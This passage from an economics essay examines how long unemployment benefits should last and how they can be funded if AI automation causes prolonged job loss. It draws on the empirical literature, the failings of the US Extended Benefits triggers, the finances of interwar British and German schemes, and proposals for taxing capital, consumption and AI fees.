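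That answer depends heavily on γ, which nobody can observe directly. If γ is 4 instead of 2, the equation balances at about 48 per cent, and American benefits look slightly too low. The condition is therefore more useful for showing what the best benefit level depends on than for calculating it.

Extending the time limit on benefits involves the same trade-off, but the added weeks help only people who are still jobless when the old limit expires. In the example above, a thirteen-week extension after week 26 would help 11 per cent of claimants in the faster market and 59 per cent in the slower one. A long transition makes an extension much more valuable as insurance. It may also make the extension more harmful, depending on how claimants respond when jobs are hard to find.

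In *Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (1997), Hugo Hopenhayn and Juan Pablo Nicolini examined how the benefit should change during a period of unemployment. They modelled an insurer who can see whether a person has a job but not how hard she is looking for one. If the benefit never changes, she loses little by staying out of work another month. They concluded that the benefit should fall steadily the longer she is unemployed, so that she always gains by finding work sooner. They also proposed a tax on her later wages that is higher the longer she was out of work. Because the tax spreads the penalty over her remaining career, the benefit need not fall so steeply.

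A fixed limit is a crude version of this schedule, in which the benefit stays level until the limit and then stops. Slovakia has moved closer to the Hopenhayn–Nicolini design. According to the OECD, the Slovak benefit used to replace 50 per cent of earnings throughout, but now falls to 40 per cent in the fourth month, 30 in the fifth and 20 in the sixth. Someone who draws it for all six months receives a fifth less in total than before.

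The case for falling benefits is weaker in practice than in the model. *The Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (Jonas Kolsrud, Camille Landais and colleagues, 2018) uses Swedish records of benefits, income and wealth to estimate the cost and value of benefit at different points in a spell of unemployment. Claimants' spending kept falling the longer they were out of work, so later payments were worth more to them. The moral hazard cost was, if anything, larger for early payments. Both findings count against cutting the benefit over time, which Beveridge had opposed on simpler grounds in 1942. A falling benefit is also hard to defend when claimants have little control over when they find a job, because it then takes most from the unluckiest people without helping anyone find work sooner.

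### How much longer people stay out of work

The clearest evidence on how time limits affect unemployment comes from Germany, where the maximum benefit duration used to rise at certain ages. A worker who lost a job just after turning 42 could claim for up to 18 months, while someone a few weeks younger could claim for up to 12. These workers were otherwise alike, so any difference in how long they stayed out of work came from the benefit. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender made this comparison using two decades of data in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (2012). Each extra month of available benefit kept people out of work for roughly three or four more days on average. The effect was no larger in recessions, when many more people exhausted their benefits.

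Even that may overstate the lasting harm. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012), in *The Long-Term Effects of Unemployment Insurance Extensions on Employment*, also counted time without work after the first spell of unemployment. This cut the estimated effect of an extension by about 25 per cent, mainly because people with longer benefits were less likely to be out of work later. That matters for recurring joblessness because a study that stops at the first new job misses any later return to unemployment.

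Cohen and Ganong combined 57 studies from many countries and found that published estimates exaggerate the effect of benefits. Researchers and journals were 8 to 13 times more likely to publish a statistically significant positive result than an insignificant one. The average elasticity was 0.24 among the most precise third of estimates and 0.58 among the least precise third. After correcting for this bias, they predicted that a 10 per cent increase in benefit duration lengthens unemployment in the United States by about 2.3 per cent. Raising the limit from 26 to 39 weeks would therefore lengthen a 20-week spell of unemployment to about 22 weeks.

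Their predictions for other places vary widely. The elasticity is 0.14 for Florida, which has a 12-week limit, and 0.80 for France, which they describe as paying for up to two years. The French figure would mean that extensions do far more harm where benefits are already long, but this pattern rests largely on a single reform in Norway, where claimants could already draw benefit for 186 weeks. The elasticity is 0.35 higher for every 50 weeks of existing benefit when that reform is included, but only 0.05 higher when it is left out. A government considering a two-year benefit should not rely on either figure.

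These studies mostly compare individuals. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, estimated the effect of an extension on a whole state's unemployment rate. In the United States, high unemployment automatically lengthens benefits, so simply comparing states would confuse cause and effect. The researchers therefore used records back to 1976 to compare states with similar unemployment whose legislatures had chosen different rules for extensions. A 13-week extension raised the unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points where benefits would otherwise have lasted less than 60 weeks, but had almost no effect where they were already longer.

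Acosta and colleagues explain the second result by pointing out that most people leave unemployment early, so few ever reach the late weeks or expect to. This explanation would not hold in a long transition. If most claimants expected to be out of work for more than a year, the late weeks would matter to nearly all of them, and extending benefits at that point might change behaviour more than it did after 2008.

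During the pandemic, Congress added $600 a week to every American unemployment payment from spring until July 2020, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. In 2021 it added $300 a week until September. Peter Ganong, Fiona Greig and colleagues used bank records to study both supplements in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2022). They found a large effect on spending but only a small effect on how quickly people found jobs.

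In June 2021, 22 states ended the pandemic unemployment programmes early. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, 2021) followed people who had been on benefit in late April. In the states that withdrew, the share receiving benefit fell by 35 percentage points more than elsewhere, but the share in work rose by only 4.4 points more. For every eight people who lost their benefit, about one more had a job. Most of the income loss fell on people who did not find work sooner.

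The pandemic is an imperfect guide because infection kept some people at home whatever they were paid, and many of the unemployed were waiting for a former employer to reopen. When Acosta and colleagues added the pandemic years to their study of longer benefits, their estimate of the effect on unemployment became larger but less certain. Still, the response to payments above full wages was much smaller than a strict moral hazard account would predict.

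Another reason not to treat all the extra time out of work as waste is that some people search for longer because they can now afford to turn down a bad job. Others do so because work has become less attractive. Schmieder and von Wachter (2016), in *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, warn that the measured increase in joblessness is therefore an imperfect guide to how much benefits discourage work.

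*Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, bears directly on the value of time on unemployment benefit during an earlier wave of automation. Brollo studied the spread of industrial robots across American commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, using robot adoption in European industries to predict American adoption so that local American slumps would not distort the result. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points and average hourly wages by about 0.8 per cent.

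In states with above-average benefits, the fall in wages was about two thirds smaller, mainly among workers without a degree. Brollo argues that the benefits gave these workers time to find jobs that suited their skills. Employment fell by about the same amount in generous states as in the others, which suggests that average wages were not held up there by the lowest-paid workers giving up looking for work. The benefits protected what people earned in their next job, but they did not increase the number of jobs or prevent the small rise in poverty that came with the robots. Higher social assistance did prevent that rise.

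The study provides little evidence on time limits, because almost every state paid benefits for about 26 weeks and generosity varied mostly in the weekly amount. It also covers a period when robots affected mainly factory work and unemployment was fairly low.

### When there are too few jobs

Everything so far assumes that when people search harder, more of them find work. Suppose instead that 100 claimants are competing for 20 vacancies, and that employers will fill all 20 however hard people search. A claimant who doubles her applications improves her own chances, but if everyone does the same, 20 people still get jobs. Cutting benefits would then make people search harder, but it would mostly change who was hired rather than how many.

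Cohen and Ganong trace the name for this, a "rat race", to Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, whose *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2018) added a second term to the Baily–Chetty condition. The new term depends on whether benefits make it easier for the remaining jobseekers to find work and on whether jobs are already too hard to find. When both are true, as in a slump with rationed jobs, the best benefit is higher than Baily and Chetty's equation implies. The new term can also make the best benefit lower. If higher benefits let workers demand higher wages, firms may offer fewer jobs, and employment then falls by more than a study of individuals would show.

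There is some direct evidence that when some unemployed people search less, others find work more easily. In 1988, Austria began offering older workers in certain regions about four years of benefits instead of about one. Rafael Lalive, Landais and Josef Zweimüller, in *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs* (2015), found that similar workers in those regions who did not qualify for the extension found jobs faster, because those who qualified competed with them less. Ioana Marinescu found a similar effect in the United States in *The General Equilibrium Impacts of Unemployment Insurance* (2017). On a large online job board, a 10 per cent increase in benefit duration after 2008 reduced applications in a state by about 1 per cent but had no clear effect on the number of vacancies. She calculated that weaker competition for jobs offset about 39 per cent of the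 extension's effect on unemployment.

The wider literature is less clear. Cohen and Ganong found five studies of benefit increases that applied to a whole labour market at once. The average elasticity in these studies was much the same as in studies of individuals, though the estimates were uncertain enough to allow a modest difference either way. This evidence does not justify concluding that moral hazard disappears in every downturn. But none of the studies covered an economy with a lasting shortage of jobs. In such an economy the rat-race argument is hard to reject, which supports Marinescu's advice to worry less about promoting employment.

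A lasting shortage of jobs would weaken the main argument for time limits, but it would also undermine the idea that the payment is insurance. If 50 out of 1,000 equally paid payroll clerks lose their jobs in a year and each draws half pay for 26 weeks, a premium of about 1.3 per cent of the clerks' wages would cover the whole cost. Each clerk pays a little for protection against a large loss that he or she will probably not suffer. If software instead replaced 900 of the clerks for good, a year of half pay for those 900 would cost four and a half times the total earnings of the remaining 100, so no premium on clerks could cover it.

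The money then has to come from people whose own jobs are safe or from the owners of the software, so the payment is redistribution rather than insurance. It may still be good policy, but it needs a different justification. Workers pay insurance premiums partly out of self-interest, while a nurse taxed to support former clerks needs some other reason to agree. The usual reason for tying the benefit to past contributions also disappears.

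A government can more easily win broad consent for long-lasting unemployment support while the effects of AI are still uncertain. Before anyone knows which occupations will disappear, permanent job loss is still an insurable risk, and both nurses and clerks have reason to join the same scheme. Once forecasts are good enough to show that nurses face less risk than clerks, the nurses would prefer to leave.

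### Did long benefits entrench joblessness in Europe?

The most serious objection to longer benefits is that they could help turn a temporary loss of jobs into a permanent one. Western Europe's unemployment rate rose from about 2 per cent in the 1960s to around 10 per cent by the mid-1980s, and in several countries about half of the unemployed had been out of work for over a year. Unemployment in the United States also rose but came down again. Many European countries paid benefits for years or indefinitely, and Richard Layard, Stephen Nickell and Richard Jackman's *Unemployment* (1991) found that countries with longer benefits tended to have more unemployment.

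In *The European Unemployment Dilemma* (1998), Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent argued that a benefit tied to a worker's old wage does little damage in calm times but can keep her out of work after a large economic change. Their argument fits automation well. Suppose a clerk earned $1,000 a week and receives a benefit of $600 with no time limit. While other firms want her skills, she can find another job at about $1,000 and will gain by taking it. If her skills lose their value, her best offer may be $550 a week as a beginner in another trade, and she is better off refusing it. The longer she waits, the more her remaining skills fade and the worse her offers get.

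This would explain why several European countries had generous benefits in the 1960s but hardly any unemployment. Because benefits were already generous then, they cannot have caused the later rise in unemployment by themselves. Olivier Blanchard and Justin Wolfers, in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment* (2000), found that the best explanation for differences between countries was that similar economic shocks did more lasting damage where benefits were long and other labour market rules were less favourable to employment. The comparison is weakened by the fact that governments also lengthened benefits in response to high unemployment, so some of the link runs from unemployment to benefits.

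Countries with shorter time limits do not consistently have less long-term unemployment. *Incidence of unemployment by duration* (2026), from Japan's national labour research institute, JILPT, gives the share of unemployed people in 2024 who had been out of work for a year or more. It was 36 per cent in Belgium, which still had no fixed limit, and 12 per cent in the United States. But it was only 10 per cent in Denmark and 14 per cent in the Netherlands, where benefits can last two years, compared with 27 per cent in Germany, where most people can claim for no more than one. These figures exclude people who have stopped looking for work, so a low share can understate how many people have been without work for a long time.

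A two-year benefit is thus compatible with little long-term unemployment, at least alongside the Danish or Dutch approach to job search and training. The European experience is stronger evidence against an open-ended benefit tied to the old wage than against a longer time-limited one. Ljungqvist and Sargent's mechanism also depends on the clerk turning down available jobs. In a long transition there are jobs she could turn down, so some limit or a gradual fall in the benefit serves a purpose. Under lasting job scarcity the mechanism does not apply, because she has no offers to refuse.

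### Why America's automatic extension rarely works

A government could lengthen benefits automatically when unemployment is high, instead of setting one limit for all conditions. Congress tried this in 1970 with Extended Benefits. The programme adds weeks of benefit once a state's unemployment figures pass a trigger level set in law. Equitable Growth says it has played an "exceedingly limited role" in recessions, and Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times. In late 2026 the programme was not active in any state.

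Acosta and colleagues describe two triggers for extra weeks of benefit. Every state must use the first, which requires the insured unemployment rate, counting only people drawing regular benefit, to average at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and to be at least 20 per cent higher than its average at the same time in the previous two years. A state that meets both conditions gets up to 13 more weeks. States may also adopt a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone who is looking for work. That rate must average at least 6.5 per cent over three months and be at least 10 per cent above its level one or two years earlier. At 8 per cent, a state can get another seven weeks.

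The comparison with earlier years switches the extension off when high unemployment lasts. Suppose a state's insured rate jumps from 2 to 5.5 per cent and stays there. In the first year, it is well above the earlier average of 2 per cent. In the second, it is still 47 per cent above the earlier average, which is now 3.75 per cent. By the third year, both earlier figures are 5.5 per cent, so the compulsory trigger turns off even though jobs are no easier to find. States reached this point after the 2008 recession. Brookings' *Unemployment insurance extended benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes* describes how Congress twice let them compare with a third earlier year.

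A slow rise may never set off the optional trigger either. If total unemployment climbs from 6.5 to 7 per cent over two years, the rate is only 8 per cent higher than at the start, and the trigger requires 10 per cent. Automation that removed jobs gradually could cause such a rise.

Another flaw of the insured rate is that it falls as long-term unemployment grows, because people who exhaust regular benefit drop out of the count. In 2020 the extension took effect in all but one state, according to the California Policy Lab's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*. By April 2021 it had ended in 33 states and territories. The California Policy Lab attributed this to the exclusion of the long-term unemployed from the count, not to a recovery in the job market.

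States with short limits are at a particular disadvantage. With a 2 per cent weekly chance of finding work, the average claimant spends about 20 weeks on a 26-week benefit but only 11 on a 12-week one. If two states with these limits lose jobs at the same pace and the 26-week state has an insured rate of 5 per cent, the 12-week state will have a rate of only about 2.6 per cent. Its workers run out of benefit sooner, which keeps the extension from starting. If the extension does start, federal rules limit the added weeks to half the regular maximum in most cases, so a 12-week state adds six weeks and a 26-week state adds 13.

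The optional trigger avoids the problem of vanishing claimants, but only 11 states had adopted it by 2007. The federal government normally pays half the cost of Extended Benefits. When it paid the full cost during the 2008 recession and again during the pandemic, many more states adopted the trigger, but most of them later dropped it. Acosta and colleagues attribute 85 per cent of all changes in states' choices to federal funding. Some states, mostly the more conservative ones, refused the trigger even when the federal government paid the full cost.

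Better thresholds and a more complete count would fix much of this for an ordinary recession, but they would not help when job losses are concentrated in a few occupations. Suppose a state has 4 per cent unemployment, and another 4 per cent of its workforce does payroll, bookkeeping and similar office work. If software puts half of those office workers out of a job and they find nothing else, total unemployment rises to 6 per cent, which is still below the 6.5 per cent trigger. If employers elsewhere in the state are hiring, the rate rises even less.

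Some states apply the same kind of average to regular benefit. Tennessee pays for only 12 weeks while its average unemployment rate is below 5.5 per cent, so a displaced bookkeeper there has less time to look for work when people in other occupations, such as waiters and nurses, are finding jobs easily. Massachusetts also looks at unemployment in each metropolitan area. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the state's limit rises from 26 to 30 weeks for everyone when annual unemployment in any one area exceeds 5.1 per cent, as it has since April 2025. Statewide unemployment was only 4.3 per cent on the centre's figures. Such a rule can respond to the closure of a town's main employer, but not to the loss of a few hundred bookkeeping jobs in every town at once.

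## Paying for benefits when contributors become claimants

Paying benefits for longer costs more, and most unemployment insurance schemes raise the money from wages. When a worker loses a job, the fund therefore starts paying benefits and stops receiving contributions from that worker's wages.

### The contribution that balances the fund

Suppose a workforce of N people all earn the same wage w when they have a job. A share u of them is unemployed, so (1 − u)N people work and contribute a share t of their wages. The fund pays a replacement rate r to a share c of the unemployed. Income equals spending when

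t × w × (1 − u)N = r × w × c × uN.

Cancelling w and N gives the break-even contribution:

t = r·c·u ÷ (1 − u).

The table uses a replacement rate of one half.

| Unemployment rate | Contribution if all the unemployed receive benefit | Contribution if a third of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% of wages | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 40% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

The contribution rises faster than unemployment because fewer workers support more claimants. When unemployment doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the contribution grows by a factor of about 2.7. The formula leaves out running costs and assumes that contributions do not affect hiring. A contribution of 33 per cent would probably eliminate some jobs, raising unemployment and the contribution further.

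The right-hand column is more realistic, since only about a third of jobseekers in OECD countries received unemployment benefit before the pandemic, partly because of time limits.

Time limits hold down c most when people are out of work for longest. With a weekly chance p of finding a job and a limit of D weeks, as before, the share of the unemployed still within the limit settles at 1 − (1 − p)^D. Suppose unemployment is 4 per cent when p is 8 per cent. If p then drops to 2 per cent and people keep losing jobs at the same rate, unemployment rises to about 14 per cent. Without a time limit, the break-even contribution for half pay would quadruple, from 2.1 to 8.3 per cent of wages. With a 26-week limit, the fund would stay affordable and the contribution would rise only from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent, because the share of the unemployed who receive benefit would fall from 89 to 41 per cent.

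### Reserves, loans and employers' bills in the United States

A fund does not have to balance every year. If unemployment is 5 per cent for eight years and then 10 per cent for two, a steady contribution of 3.2 per cent pays for half-pay benefits over the whole decade, because the fund saves in the good years. But if unemployment then stays at 10 per cent, the reserve is empty when the third bad year begins, and either the contribution has to rise to 5.6 per cent or benefits have to fall. Borrowing can also delay this choice, but the fund must then pay interest.

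Each American state keeps its unemployment taxes in its own account at the federal Treasury and borrows from the federal government when the account is empty. Many states borrowed after the 2008 recession and again during the pandemic. If a state has not repaid its loan after about two years, its employers start to pay a higher federal tax, which goes towards the debt.

The American system is also short of money because it taxes so little of each wage. The federal tax applies only to the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, a ceiling that Congress last raised in 1983. The original ceiling, set in 1939, was $3,000, which was more than most workers earned in a year. After the usual credit for state taxes, an employer owes 0.6 per cent of the $7,000, or $42 a year for each worker. States may set higher ceilings for their own taxes. Washington's is above $70,000, but California and Florida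 have kept theirs at $7,000.

To raise a share t of total pay when only a share b is taxable, a state must tax the taxable part at a rate of t ÷ b. For a worker earning $70,000 under a $7,000 ceiling, b is one tenth, so raising 1 per cent of her pay requires a 10 per cent tax. The ceiling applies separately to each worker, so an employer who fills one job with three people in a year may pay tax on $21,000. The tax is therefore largest relative to pay in low-paid and short-lived jobs, and very small relative to the high salaries of many office workers whose jobs AI might take over.

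Experience rating adjusts each employer's tax rate according to the claims of its former staff. Suppose a company has 100 clerks in a state that taxes the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay at rates from 1 to 6 per cent. It replaces 20 of them with software, and each draws $400 a week for 26 weeks, for a total of $208,000. Even if the company's rate rises from the lowest to the highest, it pays only $350 more a year for each of the 80 remaining clerks, or $28,000 in all. It would need more than seven years to cover what its former staff received. If it closes before then, other employers pay the rest.

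If the same company waits for 20 clerks to retire or resign and doesn't replace them, it pays nothing extra. People who resign can seldom claim, and the young people it would have hired never worked there. Its tax bill falls because it has fewer employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American firms had reduced the number of young people in exposed occupations by hiring fewer of them. For an employer who wants to automate, experience rating is thus a small reason to prefer a hiring freeze to layoffs.

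This is defensible in terms of the insurance accounts, because the fund pays nothing to young people whom nobody hired and so has no cost to recover from an employer. But somebody still supports them, usually their parents or the taxpayers who fund social assistance.

### Britain's fund from 1920 to 1934

Interwar Britain had the longest experience of running an unemployment fund with too many claimants. According to *Britain in the 20th Century* (Bogdanor, 2011), the fund's designers meant it to balance at 8.3 per cent unemployment, which they took to be the pre-war average. Beveridge later budgeted for almost the same rate. But unemployment averaged more than 10 per cent between the downturn of 1921 and the Great Depression, according to *Economic Relief in Recession* (Luzardo-Luna and Paker, 2024).

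The expanded scheme began in November 1920 with a reserve of £22 million and spent it within eight months (Hansard, 1930). In March 1921 Parliament allowed the fund to borrow for the first time, up to £10 million.

Ministers could have protected the fund by letting benefits run out on schedule, but Bogdanor explains that this would have left about 800,000 people, many of them former soldiers, with only the poor law and its workhouses. Lloyd George, the prime minister, thought no government could survive the public anger if it used force against starving men who had fought for it.

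Governments therefore kept paying people whose contributions no longer entitled them to benefit. They called these payments "uncovenanted" benefit at first, then "extended" benefit and, from 1927, "transitional" benefit. Luzardo-Luna and Paker find that benefits had essentially no time limit between April 1928 and November 1931. Officials tried to limit claims by requiring people to prove they were genuinely seeking work. Bogdanor notes that in a Welsh mining valley this could mean walking to the next town to ask for jobs that everyone knew did not exist.

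The fund's debt at the end of selected financial years comes from Hansard (1933).

| End of March | Debt |
|---|---|
| 1922 | £14.0 million |
| 1926 | £7.2 million |
| 1927 | £24.7 million |
| 1929 | £36.0 million |
| 1930 | £39.0 million |
| 1931 | £75.4 million |
| 1932 | £115.0 million |

In the mid-1920s the fund repaid about half its debt. The debt then more than tripled in the year of the General Strike and the long coal stoppage, and had reached £36.9 million by June 1929, a few months before the Wall Street crash (Hansard, 1930).

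The slump then cut contributions while raising claims. By February 1931 the unemployment register had reached 2,624,000, an increase of 1,115,000 in a year. Hansard's *Unemployment Insurance Money No 2* records the government's statement that the fund would balance only with about a million claimants, plus those on transitional benefit. A million was roughly 8 per cent of the insured workforce. The Exchequer, the government's central account, had been paying for transitional benefit since 1929.

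Parliament repeatedly raised the unemployment fund's borrowing limit. In January 1931 the fund had £7 million left to borrow, enough to last until early March (Hansard, 1931). On 3 March, the *Unemployment Insurance Act 1931* (UK Parliament, 1931) raised the limit to £90 million. In the financial year that ended that month, the fund borrowed £36.4 million on top of the £35.5 million it received from the Exchequer (Hansard, 1931). The government soon needed another £25 million. The minister told MPs that this would last until January 1932 if registered unemployment averaged 2.5 million, but only until October 1931 if it averaged three million (Hansard's *Unemployment Insurance No 4 Bill*).

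At the end of July 1931, a committee led by Sir George May forecast a government deficit of £120 million and proposed cutting unemployment benefit by 20 per cent. Banks had been failing in Austria and Germany, and investors were withdrawing money from London. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government had no majority in Parliament and wanted a foreign loan to defend the pound. On 23 August the cabinet voted 11 to 9 for a 10 per cent cut in benefit. With so many senior ministers opposed, MacDonald could not carry it out, and his government fell. He then led a new National Government, mostly of Conservatives and Liberals, which made the cut, but Britain still left the gold standard in September.

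The National Government also raised contributions, tightened the qualifying rules, brought back a limit on how many weeks people could draw benefit, and introduced a means test for transitional benefit. Luzardo-Luna and Paker report that these changes excluded 800,000 people. When the fund reached its £115 million borrowing limit in March 1932, the Exchequer took over its further deficits. By October 1933 the Exchequer had also refunded £141 million for transitional payments.

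The Unemployment Act of 1934 divided claimants into two groups. People with recent contributions drew insurance benefit for a limited time, and a new Unemployment Assistance Board gave others means-tested support funded by general taxation. The insurance fund still owed £105.7 million (Hansard, 1935). *From Unemployment Insurance to Assistance in interwar Britain* (2011) traces the separate assistance system back to the earlier decision to pay benefit for longer than contributions justified.

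About a third of the fund's final debt dated from before the slump. This earlier debt is the best evidence on lasting unemployment, and it suggests that a decade of around 10 per cent unemployment strained the fund but did not ruin it. The other two thirds built up in two years of world depression. The bank failures, the gold standard and the government's lack of a majority also contributed heavily to the political crisis. Britain is therefore weak evidence that lasting unemployment must bankrupt an insurance scheme.

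The debt understates the cost of supporting the long-term unemployed, because the Exchequer paid for most of them separately after 1929. The fund also entered the slump with no reserve because of earlier unemployment, much of it concentrated in industries such as coal, textiles and heavy manufacturing. In 1931 unemployment averaged 32.4 per cent in Wales but 12.2 per cent in London. A national fund could use contributions from London to support Wales, which separate regional schemes could not have done.

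The scheme ran up debts, but it protected many people. Luzardo-Luna and Paker estimate that without the benefits, 44 per cent more counties would have had average expected earnings too low to keep a family out of poverty. Expected earnings combine wages with the risk of unemployment. The estimate covers only the direct effect of the payments, not any effect on job search or wages.

### Germany shortened benefits instead

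Germany's national scheme started in October 1927 with a contribution of 3 per cent of wages. Luzardo-Luna and Paker note that the government was already cutting benefits to save money before the Depression. In March 1930 Hermann Müller's coalition broke up over how to cover the fund's deficit. By October the contribution had risen to 6.5 per cent. In June 1932 Franz von Papen's government reduced benefits again and allowed only six weeks of payments before a means test.

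The break-even formula helps explain why a contribution that had more than doubled was still too small. At 30 per cent unemployment, roughly the German rate in 1932, a 6.5 per cent contribution can fund half pay for only about 30 per cent of the unemployed. By early 1933 about one in six registered unemployed people drew insurance. Most of the others relied on emergency benefit or relief from their town.

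Germany's scheme was only two years old when the slump began, so it is little guide to how such a fund would cope with high unemployment in an otherwise healthy economy. But it is a clear case of a government protecting an insurance fund by moving its claimants onto support from towns, which were also losing tax revenue in the slump.

### When output grows faster than wages

Unlike a slump, automation can take work from people while making the economy richer. The interwar governments were trying to pay more claimants out of a shrinking economy. A government facing automation may have more income to tax, but less of it will be wages.

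A falling labour share does not by itself unbalance an unemployment fund. Contributions and benefits both depend on wages, so the labour share does not appear in the break-even formula. If people keep their jobs while a growing part of national income goes to the owners of machines, the fund needs the same contribution as before. The difficulty is greater for hospitals, schools and social assistance, because their costs may grow with the whole economy while much of the tax that funds them comes from wages.

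In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect for the European Union. In their model, governments tax labour income at 37 per cent and capital income at 19.6 per cent, close to the 2023 averages. Capital takes over another 5 per cent of the tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent of those in public services. Investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged rate of return, and everyone stays employed.

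The economy grows by 12 per cent, but wages rise by only 2.8 per cent while capital income rises by 23 per cent. If public services expand in line with what people want as they get richer, the deficit before interest payments grows by 0.87 per cent of value added. Nearly all of this increase arises because about 4.5 per cent of value added moves from labour to capital, where the tax rate is 17.4 percentage points lower. This shift reduces tax revenue by roughly 0.8 per cent of value added (4.5 × 0.174). If governments instead provide exactly the same services as before, growth reduces the deficit by 1.54 per cent of value added.

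In the main estimates, spending on pensions and other cash benefits grows as fast as the economy. If governments instead raised benefits only in line with wages, this spending would fall by 1.5 per cent of value added, more than offsetting the larger deficit. Claimants would be slightly better off than before but would fall well behind the owners of capital.

Bastani and colleagues leave out any rise in unemployment, which could easily cost more than the shift from labour to capital. If unemployment rises from 5 to 10 per cent and all the unemployed receive half pay, the contribution needed to cover their benefits rises by 2.9 per cent of wages. With wages at 52 per cent of value added, as in the EU, that is about 1.5 per cent of value added. The government would also lose the tax on the wages of those who lost their jobs.

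### What governments could tax instead of wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could ever raise. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax rises, the maximum as a share of output is

s ÷ (1 + ε·s).

With ε at 0.5, a government can collect at most 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, and 26 per cent when it is 30 per cent. Output would have to grow by about 77 per cent for the maximum in dollars to stay the same after that fall. No government should aim for these limits, which require tax rates of 77 and 87 per cent, but they show how far growth could make up for a falling labour share.

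Korinek and Lockwood would first tax consumption. A consumption tax at a constant rate reaches people who live off wealth as well as those who live off wages, and it does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. They calculate that a rate of about 37.5 per cent could replace all current American taxes, dividing taxes, which are about a quarter of national income, by consumption, which is about two thirds. This assumes that people do not spend less or evade the tax.

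Unemployed people would also pay this tax. With it, a weekly benefit of $600 would buy only what $436 buys without it. In the model, the government returns the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, so poorer people gain overall. A real government that kept the revenue would have to raise benefits to preserve their purchasing power.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the return on capital into the normal return, which investors need before they will invest, and rents, which are profits above that level. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, so they would tax it only where consumption taxes reach their practical limits. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment, because investors would go ahead without them. But rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

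Consumption taxes would fail in a more extreme future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate is around 4 per cent, the rate at which people are thought to discount the future. That result is of little use for today's unemployment systems because the model assumes that humans own no capital.

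Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, rank the options by their effect on inequality and favour taxing capital, including computing hardware and robots. They expect a tax on AI services, such as a charge per token (the small unit of text that a language model processes), to work for a while and then become less effective. Once AI can do all essential work, they argue, software becomes abundant while machines and chips remain scarce, so most income goes to the owners of the hardware. The model deliberately leaves out how investors would respond to a capital tax, which was Korinek and Lockwood's main objection to such a tax.

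In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) reaches a nearly opposite view of where the lasting profit will be. In this simulation, foreign companies own the AI models and charge licence fees worth about an eighth of a country's output. Taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing power or tokens largely miss this money because it leaves the country as a fee, but it can be reached by a digital services tax or a tax withheld from the fee before it goes abroad. Without avoidance, a 12 per cent levy on these fees would raise 1.5 per cent of output, about what the extra unemployment in the EU example would cost.

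Wossnig disagrees with Growiec and colleagues because they make different assumptions about competition. Wossnig fixes AI owners' fees as a share of the work that AI does, as if the owners could keep charging well above cost. Growiec and colleagues assume that pay roughly follows what each input contributes, so the share going to abundant software shrinks. A tax on AI companies' fees will keep raising money if a few companies continue to dominate, but if rivals or free models drive prices down, the money will be in hardware, land and ordinary company profits. Nobody can yet tell which will happen, so funding a permanent benefit from a token tax alone would be rash.

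The models give more similar results when the owners live abroad. In Bastani and colleagues' model, if foreign investors finance all the new capital and pay no tax where they invest, the deficit grows by 2.9 per cent of value added, even with public services held constant. If governments tax that capital where firms use it, the increase is only 0.2 per cent with constant services and 0.8 per cent with growing ones. So Britain or Slovakia may need different taxes from the United States, where many of the leading AI companies and their owners are based.

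Governments have changed what they tax in response to economic shifts before, though sometimes late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points to the arrival of the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and the spread of value added tax in the second half. Many countries already have a value added tax they could raise, which would help in a long transition, whereas a treaty on taxing AI profits would come too late for workers whose benefits run out next year.

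### Are pensions a precedent?

Despite these worries, a rich country can afford lasting support for a large jobless population. Rich countries already pay pensions to tens of millions of people who do not work, often for twenty years or more. The European Union has roughly one person over 65 for every two people in work. If each person over 65 received half the average wage, the cost would be 25 per cent of wages. Unemployment would have to reach 33 per cent for there to be as many unemployed people per worker.

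In one respect, automation is easier to pay for than ageing. If a clerk retires and nobody replaces her, the economy loses her work, but if software replaces her, the work still gets done, usually at lower cost. The goods and services that used to support her still exist, so the welfare state has to transfer some of the income they generate to her.

But workers would have to support the unemployed as well as pensioners. Suppose there are 95 people in work, 5 unemployed and 48 pensioners, and every unemployed person and pensioner receives half a worker's wage. These benefits cost about 28 per cent of total wages. If unemployment rises from 5 to 20 per cent, they cost 42.5 per cent. Pensions account for around a third of the increase, because 80 workers now have to pay for the pensions that 95 paid for before.

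Ageing also gives governments decades of warning. The European Commission's 2024 projections, which Bastani and colleagues cite, show age-related public spending in the EU rising by 1.2 per cent of GDP between 2022 and 2070. The larger deficit in their main automation scenario is about two thirds the size of that increase. If the labour share kept falling at its pace since the 1970s, that scenario would take 25 to 50 years to arrive, and governments could adjust as they have to ageing. If AI brought it about in five or ten years, they would have to change taxes much faster than they have ever reformed pensions.

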